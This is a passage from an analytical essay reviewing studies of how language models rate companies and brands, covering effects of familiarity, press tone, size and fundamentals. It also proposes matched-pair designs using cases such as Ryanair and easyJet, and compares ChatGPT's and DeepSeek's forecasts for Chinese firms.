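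Industry explained 52% to 67% of the variance in the models' preferences, and broader sectors explained 16% to 31%. The models tended to favour software and internet companies over tobacco, packaged food and hotel companies. The industry figures are inflated because the study split a small sample into 27 industries, many with only a few companies, and the averages of such small groups differ by chance. Judging by the published test statistics, industry would appear to explain around 40% of the variance even if the scores were random. After adjusting for this, industry explains roughly 23% to 41%, which is still a good reason to compare companies within the same industry.

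The sample size is unclear. The paper reports about 300 companies in one place and about 150 in others, but the widths of its confidence intervals imply 86 to 100. The paper suggests that the models favour large companies because training text contains more about them. That is plausible, but the study did not measure the amount or tone of writing about each company.

### What models know about large companies

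Models know more about large companies. Shah and colleagues used a logistic regression to estimate how the odds that a model gave a company's revenue correctly changed with the company's market value. The odds were 2.5 to 3.6 times as high for a company with ten times the market value, depending on the model. For Llama-3-70B, the figure was about 2.7, so if the model answered correctly for 30% of companies of one size, it would answer correctly for about 54% of companies ten times as large.

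The models also did better on companies that investors watched closely. The odds of a correct answer rose by 11% to 77% with a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of people who held the company's stock on Robinhood, a share-trading app. They rose by 6% to 11% with the same increase in how often people opened the company's official filings. A measure of attention from professional investors raised the odds by only 1% to 2%, but it compares each company's current attention with its own recent past, so a company that is always in the news can score low. Shah and colleagues tested each characteristic separately, so the results for attention may partly reflect size.

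The models also gave more wrong answers about large companies. Shah and colleagues counted a revenue figure as a hallucination if it was at least 10% off, and counted replies with no figure separately. For a company with ten times the market value, the odds of a hallucination were about 1.1 times as high for GPT-4o and 1.8 times as high for Llama-3-8B. Correct and wrong figures can both become more common because the models give a figure more often for large companies.

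A model's ranking may therefore follow fundamentals among large companies, where it has memorized some results, but mostly familiarity among small ones. One coefficient for all companies would hide this difference, so it is worth estimating the effect of fundamentals separately for each group. A model could also weight profits heavily but have memorized the wrong figures, so that its ranking has little relationship with the real accounts.

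### Investment advice that favours a few companies

Much of the investment advice that models give concerns a few very large companies. Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, asked seven models to recommend stocks, funds, cryptocurrencies and savings accounts. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, all since superseded. The 16,200 prompts varied details such as the investor's budget, time horizon and risk tolerance.

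Zhi and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini index. If $x_i$ is the number of times the model recommended product $i$, or the amount of money it put into it, and the $n$ products run from least to most recommended, the index is

$$G = \frac{2\,(x_1 + 2x_2 + \dots + n x_n)}{n\,(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n)} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

The index is 0 if a model recommends three stocks equally often, and about 0.47 if it recommends them 1, 1 and 8 times. With many products, it is close to 1 when one product gets all the recommendations. The index averaged 0.95 for the money that models put into stocks.

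That figure is hard to interpret without a benchmark. A fund that held every US company in proportion to its market value would also have a high index, because a few companies account for much of the market. The index also leaves out products that a model never recommended. A model that always put equal amounts into the same five stocks would score 0, although its advice would be very narrow.

Each company's share of the models' picks is more informative. Qwen-Plus put 31.6% of its stock investments into Apple, which made up less than a tenth of the value of the US market. Microsoft accounted for 23.3% of GPT-4o's stock recommendations. Since GPT-4o recommended about 3.5 stocks per answer, Microsoft appeared in around 83% of its answers. All seven models had Microsoft among their top three stocks by amount invested, and six had Apple among their top two. Llama-3.1-405B showed no preference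 for Apple, so size alone can't explain every model's choices. Telling the models to be fair, to reason step by step or to answer quickly lowered the index by only 0.02 on average.

In their discussion, Zhi and colleagues say that the models favour companies with high media exposure over ones with solid fundamentals, but their main analysis measured neither media exposure nor fundamentals. Apple and Microsoft get a lot of coverage, but they are also huge and very profitable, so the models could favour them for their press, their size or their profits. Lee and colleagues found that most of the models they tested leaned towards large companies when the evidence for and against each stock was balanced.

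### Known brands against invented ones

Researchers can isolate the effect of a familiar name by comparing it with an invented one and keeping all else the same. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave models lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. The products had the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. If the name had made no difference, they would have picked it about 10% of the time.

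The real brand lost most of this advantage when an invented rival was clearly better. In direct comparisons, the models picked the better product from the invented brand about 97% of the time. The invented brand won 64% of trials even when its rating was only 0.1 stars higher. Chu and Hou estimate that it would win half of the trials with a lead of 0.075 stars, based on interpolation between the results for equal ratings and for a 0.1-star lead.

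The models varied widely around this average. When the invented brand had the 0.1-star advantage, GPT-4o mini chose it in 92% of trials and Gemini in 83%, but Claude in only 22%. Larger rating advantages alone raised Claude's figure to at most 42.5%.

In another experiment, Chu and Hou varied the quality of the products and asked for a ranking of all ten. The table gives the average rank of a product, where 1 is best.

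| Product quality | Real brand | Invented brand |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 1.50 | 5.62 |
| Low | 9.61 | 9.98 |

The brand name mattered mainly for products of medium quality. Overall, product details explained 82.4% of the variance in rank and the brand explained only 1.2%. These shares depend on which products the researchers chose, and the brand's share would have been much larger if all the products had been of medium quality.

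Marketing language could also overcome the real brand's advantage. When one invented brand's description included claims such as a made-up clinical trial, the models recommended it in 73% of trials, although the products were otherwise identical. Chu and Hou calculate that such claims had the same effect as about 0.17 extra stars. When all nine invented brands made such claims, the claims no longer set any product apart, and the models again recommended the real brand, in 94% of trials.

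The preference for known names extends beyond skincare to Anker cables and Duracell batteries, which had the same advantage over invented rivals. Adding a search step can remove this advantage. In a small test, the search step passed the model the products whose descriptions best matched the question. The real brand usually ranked near the bottom of the search results. When the model received only five products, the real brand was never among them, so the model couldn't recommend it.

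These experiments don't separate familiarity from tone. As Chu and Hou point out, a model associates a real brand's name with everything it has learned about the brand, including endorsements and customers' opinions. A useful further test would compare an invented brand with a real one that has a terrible reputation. If familiarity alone explains the preference, the model should still choose the real brand when the products are identical.

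### Recognition and popularity

A model may favour any brand it recognises, or it may favour brands more the more popular they are. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) tested these possibilities separately in *The Popular Get More Popular*. They asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, to rank five product pages for each of 24 Italian shopping questions. They changed only the brand and product names on one of the pages.

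| Comparison | Positions gained, out of five |
|---|---|
| Original brand and product, compared with invented ones | 0.44 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.69) |
| Less popular real brand, compared with an invented brand | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.30) |
| More popular real brand, compared with a less popular real brand | 0.05 (not significant) |

In the last two comparisons, the product name was invented for both brands. Making one brand at least four times as popular as the other made no clear difference. Recognition seems to have mattered, but not additional popularity. The effect of an invented name was much smaller than in Chu and Hou's first experiment, probably because the product pages gave the models much more to compare. The models could also sometimes guess the original brand from the text, naming it correctly in 38% of attempts when asked.

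Popularity did seem to matter when models had to name brands themselves. Monaco and colleagues put 80 questions about sport, fashion and beauty, insurance, and travel to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's sonar. They collected 19,200 answers, half of them with web search on, and measured the popularity of 1,176 brands by the number of Google searches for their names. With web search on, the models mentioned the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand.

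The difference was small in absolute terms. A brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in about 0.9 more answers out of 100, and letting the models search the web barely changed this. One reason may be that the models' search queries come partly from memory. In travel, 45% of the most popular brands that GPT mentioned were already in its first search queries, compared with 7% of the least popular ones. Giving the model a short description of the buyer weakened the effect of popularity somewhat, perhaps because it then had more information than just the product category.

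These two sets of results are compatible. Popularity may make a model more likely to include a company when it writes its own list, but matter much less when the prompt supplies the names. A researcher who asks a model to list the best companies is therefore more likely to find an effect of popularity than one who asks it to choose between two named companies.

### Large brands that models leave out

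*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) found little evidence that models favour popular brands. With search off, the researchers asked six models for up to five brands of cordless drill, hiking jacket, coffee maker, cat food or boat cruise. They asked each model 40 times per category and scored each brand by how often it appeared and how high it ranked.

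Many large brands never appeared in the models' recommendations, including Craftsman and Black+Decker for drills, L.L.Bean for hiking jackets, and Philips for coffee makers. Malthouse and colleagues compared the rankings with salience scores from BrandZ, a commercial database of brands. These scores measure how readily consumers think of a brand. In most categories, the scores had little relationship with the models' recommendations. Among cruise lines, Disney had a high score of 111 but hardly ever appeared, while Viking scored only 70 and ranked well.

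The disagreement with Monaco and colleagues is smaller than it seems, because the two studies define popularity differently. Malthouse and colleagues also found that Google searches for a brand together with a product, such as a drill or a hiking jacket, correlated with the models' recommendations at 0.63. BrandZ covers broader categories, such as power tools or clothing. L.L.Bean can be a famous clothing brand without being the first one that people, or models, associate with hiking jackets.

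The two studies also chose brands differently. Monaco and colleagues included a brand only if at least one model mentioned it five or more times, so their data would omit a famous brand that models never mention. Malthouse and colleagues took most of their brands from outside sources, which let them find famous brands that the models left out. But they compared mostly major brands, and popularity may matter less among these than between a major brand and an obscure one.

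Price and reputation may matter too. For drills and hiking jackets, the models favoured premium brands such as DeWalt, Milwaukee, Patagonia and Arc'teryx over cheaper, mass-market ones. This fits Parikh's finding that models tend to name market leaders but recommend more specialised brands. But the pattern didn't hold in the other three categories.

The models had information about brands they left out of their lists. When the prompts described a particular buyer and their needs, Craftsman rose from 0% to 35% of lists and L.L.Bean from 0% to 5%. When the prompts also used phrases from the brands' marketing, the figures rose to 81% and 89%. A company's absence from a model's list is therefore weak evidence that the model rates it poorly or lacks information about it. Naming both companies in the question avoids this problem.

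The study also counted news articles about each brand but didn't measure their tone. In an ordinary regression, brands with more news coverage ranked higher, even with Google searches and other measures included. In ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients to make them more stable when measures overlap, the effect of news was close to zero. With only 82 brands and strongly related measures, the data can't show whether news volume matters. The articles also dated from 2025, so almost all of them came too late to affect the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the six models, which has a training cutoff of January 2025.

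### Comparing companies with equal coverage

To find out whether tone matters beyond familiarity, a researcher should compare companies with similar amounts of coverage that differs in tone. Adding coverage volume to a regression may not be enough. The regression assumes that each step up in volume has the same effect, but the experiments with invented brands suggest that recognition makes a large difference and further popularity makes little. The number of articles is also an imprecise measure of a model's familiarity with a company, so some of the effect of familiarity could still appear as an effect of tone.

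Matched pairs reduce the first problem. Suppose Northair and Southair, the invented airlines from earlier, have each been covered in about 2,000 articles over three years. They have similar revenue and returns on assets, but the average tone of the coverage is +0.3 for Northair and −0.3 for Southair. If a model prefers Northair, neither size nor the amount of coverage is a likely reason. One pair proves little, so the study needs many, with each company in only one pair. If the model prefers the company with better press in 39 of 60 pairs, or 65%, the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 77%.

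The researcher should also check that the model knows both companies about equally well. One way is to ask for each company's revenue in several past years and compare how often the model gives a figure and how often that figure is right. If the model can answer for only one company in a pair, that pair can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of familiarity.

Pairs of companies that differ mainly in the amount of coverage they receive show the effect of familiarity. If a model ranks the company with more coverage higher in 80% of these pairs, but ranks the company with better press higher in only 55% of pairs with equal coverage, familiarity probably affects its rankings more than the tone of the coverage does.

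Good matches may be hard to find because companies often get the most coverage when something goes wrong. A company in a scandal must be matched with one that has just as much coverage, most of it favourable, and few small companies have that. The results would therefore apply mainly to large companies.

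## Companies with bad press and strong results

Discordant companies are the most informative ones, as the regression equation shows. With the terms for volume, size and industry left out, a company's predicted score is $aT + bF$, where $T$ is tone and $F$ is fundamentals. A company one standard deviation above average on both scores $a + b$. A company with bad press and strong results, one standard deviation below average on tone and one above on fundamentals, scores $b - a$.

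In the earlier example, where $a$ was 0.40 and $b$ was 0.20, these scores are +0.60 and −0.20. The first score is positive whichever weight is larger, but the second is negative if tone has more weight and positive if fundamentals do.

### Choosing the companies by rule

People tend to remember companies that got an unusually large amount of bad press, so a list made from memory confounds negative tone with heavy coverage. People also remember how each story ended, and a researcher who has already seen the model's answers may think first of examples that fit them. Asking a language model to suggest companies has the same problems.

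Reputation rankings don't avoid this, because many of them also start with the companies people remember. According to Axios (2026), the market research firm Harris Poll begins its annual list of 100 companies by asking people to name the two companies with the best reputations and the two with the worst. It asked 6,226 Americans, and another 18,523 people then rated the 100 companies with the most nominations. A company with a mildly bad reputation may never make the list.

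A rule fixed before the researcher sees the model's ranking is safer:

1. Take a complete list, such as the 500 largest listed companies in a country, and a period that ends before the model's training cutoff.
2. Keep the companies in the top third on fundamentals, adjusted for industry.
3. Of these, keep the ones in the bottom third on media tone.
4. Match each one with a rival in the same industry that has better press, weaker results, similar coverage volume, and between half and twice the revenue.

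The second step adjusts for industry but the third does not, so many of the companies may come from industries with generally bad press, such as tobacco. Their rivals will often have bad press too, which makes the fourth step hard to satisfy. Repeating the selection with tone adjusted for industry would show how much the list changes.

### How few companies qualify

If tone and fundamentals were unrelated, a third of a third of the companies would qualify, or about 56 of 500. But good results tend to go with good press, so fewer do. Suppose both measures are in standard deviations and follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. The top third then starts at 0.43 and the bottom third ends at −0.43, so the expected number is

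$$500 \times P(F > 0.43 \text{ and } T < -0.43)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the probability is about 0.047, which gives 23 companies.

| Correlation between tone and fundamentals | Companies expected to qualify, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56 |
| 0.3 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 23 |
| 0.7 | 11 |

The same numbers apply to companies with good press and weak results, so a correlation of 0.5 gives about 47 discordant companies in total. A stricter rule that uses the top and bottom quarters would leave only about 9 of each kind.

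Even 23 matched pairs don't allow a precise answer. If the model prefers the rival with better press in 15 of them, or 65%, the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 84%. The result would differ significantly from chance only if the model preferred that rival in at least 17 pairs. Finding 60 companies with bad press and strong results would take a list of about 1,300 companies, and some of the 60 would have no suitable rival.

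Measurement error also makes the gap between the selected companies' press and results look larger than it is. If the fundamentals index has a reliability of 0.6, companies that measure 1.0 standard deviation above their industry average are actually about 0.6 above it, on average. Bad press lowers that estimate a little further, because companies with worse press tend to perform worse. A second measure, such as cash flow or an operating statistic, can show which companies' accounts looked strong only because of a lucky year.

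The cases below are examples that people might think of, checked against company results and surveys. They show what it looks like when a company's press and performance don't match, but they can't replace a sample chosen by rule. The surveys measure reputation or customer satisfaction, so a study would still need to score the press itself.

### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their permission. That November, Fortune published *Facebook Is the Least Trusted Major Tech Company* (2018). *Tesla and Facebook Corporate Reputation Rankings Plummet* (Reisinger, 2019) reports that Facebook, which ranked 51st in the Harris Poll's 2018 reputation ranking, fell sharply in the March 2019 ranking.

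The company's results that year were excellent. Prothom Alo's *Facebook earns record profits* reported that revenue rose 37%, from $40.6 billion to $55.8 billion. Meta, formerly Facebook, reported 2018 net income of $22.1 billion and an operating margin of 45%. Investors seem to have paid more attention to the results than to the scandals. Fortune (2019) reported that the shares rose more than 13% after the fourth-quarter announcement.

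Alphabet is the closest rival because it also earns most of its money from advertising. It had a lower operating margin than Facebook in 2018 but more than twice the revenue, so it fails the size condition in the rule. Later surveys show a clear reputation gap. In Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024), Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet score about 20% higher than Meta. *Which companies have the best and worst reputations, according to Americans?* (Giles, Sherwood News, 2026) reports that Alphabet was still rated "very good" in 2026, while people viewed Meta less favourably.

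Another weakness of this pair is that both companies develop language models. A researcher following the earlier advice about developers and their partners would leave the pair out of the main test for Google's, Meta's and Anthropic's models.

### Ryanair and easyJet

Ryanair and easyJet, both low-cost European airlines, make a better pair. Which?, a British consumer organisation, surveyed more than 5,500 travellers in October and November 2025. Ryanair came last among short-haul airlines with 55%, while easyJet scored 67%. The press reported the result, and Euronews (2026) repeated a Which? editor's advice to "fly with anyone else, if you can".

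The two airlines rank in the opposite order in their accounts. The table uses figures from Ryanair (2026) and easyJet's *Results for the twelve months ended 30 September 2025* (2025).

| Measure | Ryanair, year to March 2026 | easyJet, year to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €15.5 billion | £10.1 billion (roughly €12 billion) |
| Passengers | 208 million | 93 million |
| Operating profit as a share of revenue | 15.3% | 7.0% |
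| After-tax profit as a share of revenue | 14.0% | About 4.9% |
| Which? score | 55% | 67% |
| Satisfaction score published by the airline | 89% | 80% |
| Standard & Poor's credit rating | BBB+ | BBB+ |

easyJet's profits exclude a small amount of one-off costs, and its after-tax figure is an estimate from its dividend, which was £100 million, or 20% of after-tax profit. The average airline's profit margin was 4.2% in 2025, according to trade association figures in Sherwood News. By that standard, easyJet was close to average and Ryanair was far above it. Ryanair's return on assets was also high, at 11%.

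Whether Ryanair counts as discordant depends partly on which survey the researcher uses. In the airlines' own surveys, Ryanair's customers were more satisfied than easyJet's. The airlines have an interest in good scores and may ask different questions, so these surveys are weaker evidence than an independent one. But the Which? survey's results are unweighted, and Which? notes that they don't represent all travellers.

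Ryanair's press may also be better than its reputation with passengers. Articles about its record profit are likely to be favourable, unlike articles about its baggage fees. Averaging the two could place Ryanair outside the bottom third on tone. Separate indexes for earnings stories and other stories would show whether the bad press is mostly about service.

The two airlines' credit ratings are equal, so using them in place of fundamentals would hide the difference in profitability.

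### WeWork and the reverse case

People often suggest WeWork, an office-rental company, as an example of good press and weak results. The prospectus for its planned stock market listing, published in August 2019, showed a 2018 loss of about $1.9 billion on revenue of about $1.8 billion. Its press is harder to classify. Much of the earlier coverage was about its rapid growth and its founder's ambitions, but coverage became much more critical after the prospectus came out. A researcher who averaged tone over all of 2019 might find that WeWork doesn't qualify.

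IWG, which owns the office brand Regus, is WeWork's natural rival. It was profitable and had more revenue than WeWork. The pair is only a candidate for the reverse case, good press and weak results, unless an index of articles from before August 2019 confirms that WeWork's press was good.

### What each kind of model would answer

Suppose someone asks the model "Which company is better run?" and the model has access only to what people had published by the date in the table. The answers are based on the assumptions that the press agreed with the surveys and that WeWork's early coverage was favourable.

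| Pair | Model that follows tone | Model that follows fundamentals | Model that follows size, measured by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryanair or easyJet, May 2026 | easyJet | Ryanair | Ryanair |
| Facebook or Alphabet, early 2019 | Alphabet | Facebook | Alphabet |
| WeWork or IWG, early 2019 | WeWork | IWG | IWG |

If a model chose Ryanair, we couldn't tell whether it was responding to profits or size. The same model's choice between Facebook and Alphabet would help, because the larger company has the weaker margin. A full study should include about as many pairs in which the company with bad press and strong results is the larger one as pairs in which it is the smaller one. It should balance the amount of news coverage in the same way, since Facebook was probably in the news more than Alphabet in 2018 despite having less revenue.

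### Ethical disapproval

A model may rate a company low because it judges the company's business harmful. Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro cigarettes outside the United States, is profitable and has bad press. If a model ranks it below a less profitable food company, the reason could be a judgment about smoking. That judgment may come from medical research or from the developer's tuning, and the model might make it even if the company's press were excellent.

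Giles links Meta's poor reputation to ethical concerns about social media, which have led some countries to introduce bans. A low rating for Meta could therefore mostly reflect a judgment about how its products affect users, rather than the tone of articles about the company.

Comparing companies within an industry removes much of the problem. Any bias a model has against cigarettes should apply to British American Tobacco too, so the model's choice between the two tobacco companies depends more on other things. But both may have bad press, which leaves little difference in tone to test.

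Researchers can also ask several questions about the same pair of companies. If the model rates Philip Morris as better run and more profitable than the food company, but rates the food company as "better", the last answer probably reflects ethics. If it also rates the food company as better run, ethical disapproval may be affecting its ratings of management, or it may be following the tone of the press coverage. Removing industries such as tobacco, gambling and weapons from the sample can partly separate these two explanations. If the preference for companies with good press then disappears, it came mostly from the model's disapproval of those industries.

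### Risks that the accounts don't yet show

If bad press warns of a fine or lawsuit that has not yet reduced profits, the company is less discordant than its accounts suggest.

After Facebook reported strong results for 2018, for example, one analyst warned that European regulators had not finished investigating its privacy practices, according to Fortune. The first large cost came from a US regulator. In the first quarter of 2019, Facebook set aside $3 billion for an expected settlement with the Federal Trade Commission over its handling of user data. The company, now Meta, reported an operating margin of 22% for that quarter, down from 46% a year earlier. The $3 billion accounts for about 20 of the 24 percentage points.

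The final settlement was $5 billion, and Facebook's operating margin for 2019 was 34%. Without the settlement it would have been about 41%, so most of the fall from 45% in 2018 came from a risk that the press had covered that year but that the 2018 profit did not reflect. Even 34% is a high margin. The press was right that there would be a cost, but a model would have been wrong to treat Facebook as a weak business because of it.

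A researcher can sometimes estimate how much an unrecorded risk matters. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority fined Ryanair €256 million. Ryanair is appealing and has recorded only €85 million of the fine as a cost. Subtracting the other €171 million would lower its after-tax margin from 14.0% to 12.9%, still far above easyJet's. The fine therefore doesn't justify ranking Ryanair below easyJet on profitability.

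Most risks are harder to estimate than a fine of a known amount. Company reports usually describe major lawsuits and investigations in their notes, so the researcher can repeat the analysis without the companies that have them. If the model rates companies with bad press lower only when they face a serious legal case, it may be responding to risk. If it also does so when the bad press is about matters such as rude staff or an unpopular chief executive, legal risk is a less likely explanation.

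### Later events in the training data

A pair of companies can stop being a useful test if press coverage and performance later come to favour the same company. WeWork filed for bankruptcy in 2023, and articles about its collapse now far outnumber the favourable ones from before 2019. A model that ranks companies by the tone of their coverage and one that ranks them by fundamentals would both put WeWork below IWG today.

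The Facebook case has the same problem, because current models' training data covers the 2019 settlement and the company's later profits. The 2018 figures help show how press and performance can differ, but they can't be used to test how a current model judges the company from memory.

For that test, a company must still have bad press and strong results near the model's training cutoff. Ryanair published its accounts for the year to March 2026 on 18 May 2026, so for a model whose training data ended in early 2026, the researcher should use the previous year's accounts. Ryanair's operating margin that year was 11.2%, still higher than easyJet's.

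The forward test can then use results from after the cutoff. easyJet's adjusted profit before tax fell from £665 million to £71 million in the year to September 2026, according to Zonebourse's *easyJet dans les turbulences avant Apollo*. Ryanair's half-year profit also fell, by 15% to €2.15 billion, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Ryanair : le bénéfice net semestriel recule de 15%* (2026). Combining that report with Ryanair's annual accounts gives a profit of about €1.9 billion for the year to September, before the charge for the Italian fine. This is about 12% of revenue, compared with less than 1% for easyJet even before tax.

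A model that preferred Ryanair in early 2026 would therefore have picked the airline that did better. But conflict in the Middle East had raised fuel prices, and the two airlines had fixed the price of different shares of their fuel in advance, so this pair alone can't show whether the model had recognised a stronger company or was lucky. A tone index for the pair should end before the summer of 2026, when the investment firm Apollo agreed to buy easyJet, because later coverage of easyJet is partly about the takeover.

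### No published ratings of these pairs

No published study appears to report how language models rate companies chosen for their bad press and strong results, or how they choose between the companies in these three pairs. The answers in the table above are predictions based on the definitions, and a real model might answer differently.

The closest evidence on airlines is Parikh's brand study, in which models mostly named Delta but picked Singapore Airlines. That pick matches passengers' opinions in the Which? survey, where Singapore Airlines came first among long-haul airlines with 81% and Delta was near the bottom with 70%. However, the models were asked which airline to recommend to a consumer, so service quality was relevant, and Parikh did not compare the airlines' press or financial accounts.

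## Two models with different news about the same companies

Two language models may have learned about the same company from different news. If they disagree about the company, its results can't be the whole explanation, because those are the same for both models. Chinese companies suit this test because Chinese media write far more about most of them than American media do. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) compared forecasts for these companies by DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which they call ChatGPT 4.1. Newer models have since replaced both.

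### Why compare two models

Suppose a model's judgment of a company depends on tone and fundamentals, as in the earlier regression, and on how generous the model is to companies in general:

$$J_{im} = u_m + aT_{im} + bF_i + e_{im}$$

Here $u_m$ is the general generosity of model $m$, and $T_{im}$ is the tone of the news about company $i$ that the model learned from. Fundamentals, $F_i$, are the same for both models. Subtracting DeepSeek's judgment ($D$) from ChatGPT's ($C$) gives

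$$J_{iC} - J_{iD} = (u_C - u_D) + a\,(T_{iC} - T_{iD}) + (e_{iC} - e_{iD})$$

Because the companies are the same, their fundamentals cancel out when the two models are compared. The researcher doesn't need an index of fundamentals, so errors in such an index can't make tone look more important than it is.

However, the subtraction works only if both models have learned the accounts equally well and give them the same weight. If ChatGPT's weight were 0.5 and DeepSeek's 0.3, $0.2F_i$ would remain, and ChatGPT's ratings would be relatively favourable to profitable companies even if both models had learned from identical news. ChatGPT may also have retained fewer Chinese companies' accounts than DeepSeek, since models recall revenue unevenly even for American companies.

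### ChatGPT's higher forecasts

Cao and colleagues tested two models on 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. For each company, they gave the models its name and ticker, told them to act as a professional financial analyst without using current online data, and asked for the share price on 31 December 2024. Both models' training data ended about five or six months before that date.

They also collected forecasts of earnings per share and descriptions of 150 to 200 words, and scored the tone of the descriptions with the Loughran–McDonald word list. They set the temperature to zero and repeated the questions a week later, and the two rounds of answers correlated above 0.95. The published prompts cover only a price and whether it will rise, so the wording of the requests for earnings forecasts and descriptions is unknown.

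ChatGPT was more optimistic on all three. Amounts are in RMB, the Chinese currency.

| Output | ChatGPT minus DeepSeek | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Share price | +2.42 RMB | 12.5% of the average actual price |
| Earnings per share | +0.40 RMB | 68% of average actual earnings |
| Tone of the description | +0.11 | About 0.4 standard deviations |

Cao and colleagues call this *foreign bias*, because human investors usually favour companies from their own country. In a 2025 version of the paper, which Alpha Architect summarised, ChatGPT also gave more "buy" recommendations, which are closer to judgments of a company than price forecasts are.

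ChatGPT's optimism did not come from better information. Its price forecasts missed the actual price by an average of 1.09 RMB more than DeepSeek's, a 12.3% larger average error. The published averages imply a mean forecast of about 22.0 RMB for ChatGPT and 19.6 for DeepSeek, while the mean actual price was 19.3.

ChatGPT's errors on earnings were 67.8% larger than DeepSeek's, but this figure is weaker evidence than the price errors. It implies that DeepSeek's average error was about 2.7 RMB per share, when companies earned only about 0.59 RMB per share on average. A few huge errors may have inflated that average error.

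The regression behind these figures controls for size, profitability and six other characteristics. These controls can't change the average difference between the models, because each company appears once for each model, with the same characteristics both times.

### Measuring the news gap

The *news gap* is the difference between two countries' media in how much positive or negative news they carry about the same company. Cao and colleagues took American coverage from RavenPack and Chinese coverage from the China Finance News Database, which both score articles by sentiment. They counted articles of at least ten sentences from June 2022 to June 2024.

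| Average articles per company | Chinese media | US media |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.93 | 1.68 |
| Negative | 14.59 | 0.79 |
| Positive | 12.35 | 0.89 |

In the slides for a talk on their paper, Wang, Cao and Yi (2026) cite Hubei Wuchangyu, a company that received a letter from China's securities regulator about improper revenue recognition and misleading disclosure. A search on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, found many negative articles about the matter. Google News had one generic article about the company, which didn't mention the letter.

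The gap in negative news is

$$\text{negative gap} = \frac{CN_{neg} - US_{neg}}{CN_{neg} + US_{neg}}$$

where $CN_{neg}$ and $US_{neg}$ are the numbers of negative articles in Chinese and American media. With 14 negative articles in Chinese media and one in American media, the gap is 13/15, or about 0.87. It is 1 if only Chinese media carried negative news and −1 if only American media did. The positive gap uses positive articles in the same way. If neither country's media carried any relevant articles, the gap is set to zero.

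A third measure, the net gap, compares how negative the two countries' coverage is overall:

$$\text{net gap} = \frac{(CN_{neg} - CN_{pos}) - (US_{neg} - US_{pos})}{CN_{neg} + CN_{pos} + US_{neg} + US_{pos}}$$

Suppose Chinese media carried 14 negative and 6 positive articles, and American media carried 1 negative and 3 positive. The net gap is then (8 + 2)/24, or about 0.42.

These measures are crude. A company with fifty negative Chinese articles and no American ones has a negative gap of 1, and so does a company with just one negative Chinese article and no American ones. At least three quarters of the companies had a negative gap of about 1, so any pattern depends on how they differ from the remaining quarter. The measures also mix tone with coverage volume, because a company that American media ignore can score 1 on both the negative and the positive gap.

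### Missing bad news and missing good news

If ChatGPT was optimistic because it had missed bad news, its forecasts should exceed DeepSeek's most where only Chinese media reported the bad news. Where it had missed good news, the difference should shrink or reverse. Cao and colleagues tested this by letting the difference between the models vary with each gap. For share prices, they estimated

$$\text{difference} = 0.31 + 2.71 \times \text{negative gap}$$

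and, in a separate regression,

$$\text{difference} = 4.43 - 5.12 \times \text{positive gap}$$

The table applies the estimates to companies with gaps of 0 and 1. Positive numbers mean that ChatGPT was more optimistic.

| Output | Negative gap of 0 | Negative gap of 1 | Positive gap of 0 | Positive gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share price, RMB | +0.31 | +3.02 | +4.43 | −0.69 |
| Earnings per share, RMB | +0.30 | +0.43 | +0.47 | +0.30 |
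| Tone of the description | +0.10 | +0.12 | +0.11 | +0.11 |

The share price results fit the prediction well. ChatGPT was most optimistic where it had probably missed bad news, and slightly more pessimistic than DeepSeek where it had probably missed good news. The paper describes the same reversal for earnings, but its coefficients imply that ChatGPT was still 0.30 RMB more optimistic than DeepSeek. Neither gap in news made a significant difference to the tone of the descriptions.

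The net gap gives similar results. For a company with a net gap of zero, the estimated price difference falls from 2.42 RMB to 0.48 RMB, which is not statistically significant. The gap therefore accounts statistically for about 80% of the difference in price forecasts, but only about 17% of the difference in earnings forecasts and 5% of the difference in tone. Most of ChatGPT's optimism about earnings, and nearly all of its more positive tone, must come from another source or from news that the measure misses.

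Even the price result could partly reflect other differences between companies, such as size, because American media mostly cover larger Chinese companies and models tend to know more about large companies. The regression controls for size and profitability, but because of the paired design, these controls can't change the estimated effect of the news gap. To adjust for size, the regression would have to let the difference between ChatGPT and DeepSeek vary with company size as well as with the news gap.

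Measuring the difference in RMB also makes it depend on the share price. If ChatGPT were 10% more optimistic about every company, the difference would be 0.5 RMB for a share worth 5 RMB and 5 RMB for one worth 50. Financial companies had an average negative gap of only 0.26, against 0.68 to 0.85 in other industries, and many Chinese bank shares trade for a few RMB. These companies would show both a small gap and a small difference even if news had no effect. Percentage differences would avoid this problem.

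Cao and colleagues looked at Chinese companies whose shares also trade on an American exchange. These companies publish more in English and get more American coverage. ChatGPT's extra optimism was 31% smaller for their share prices and 55% smaller for their earnings, but hardly different for their descriptions.

The paper doesn't report how many companies this involved. There may have been very few, since several of the largest left the New York exchange in 2022 and 2023. A small group should give a less precise estimate, yet the standard error for the price result is only 0.046, compared with 0.716 for the difference among the other companies. Standard errors clustered by industry can be far too small when the companies of interest belong to only a few industries, so the price result is less certain than its standard error suggests.

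### Adding the Chinese news

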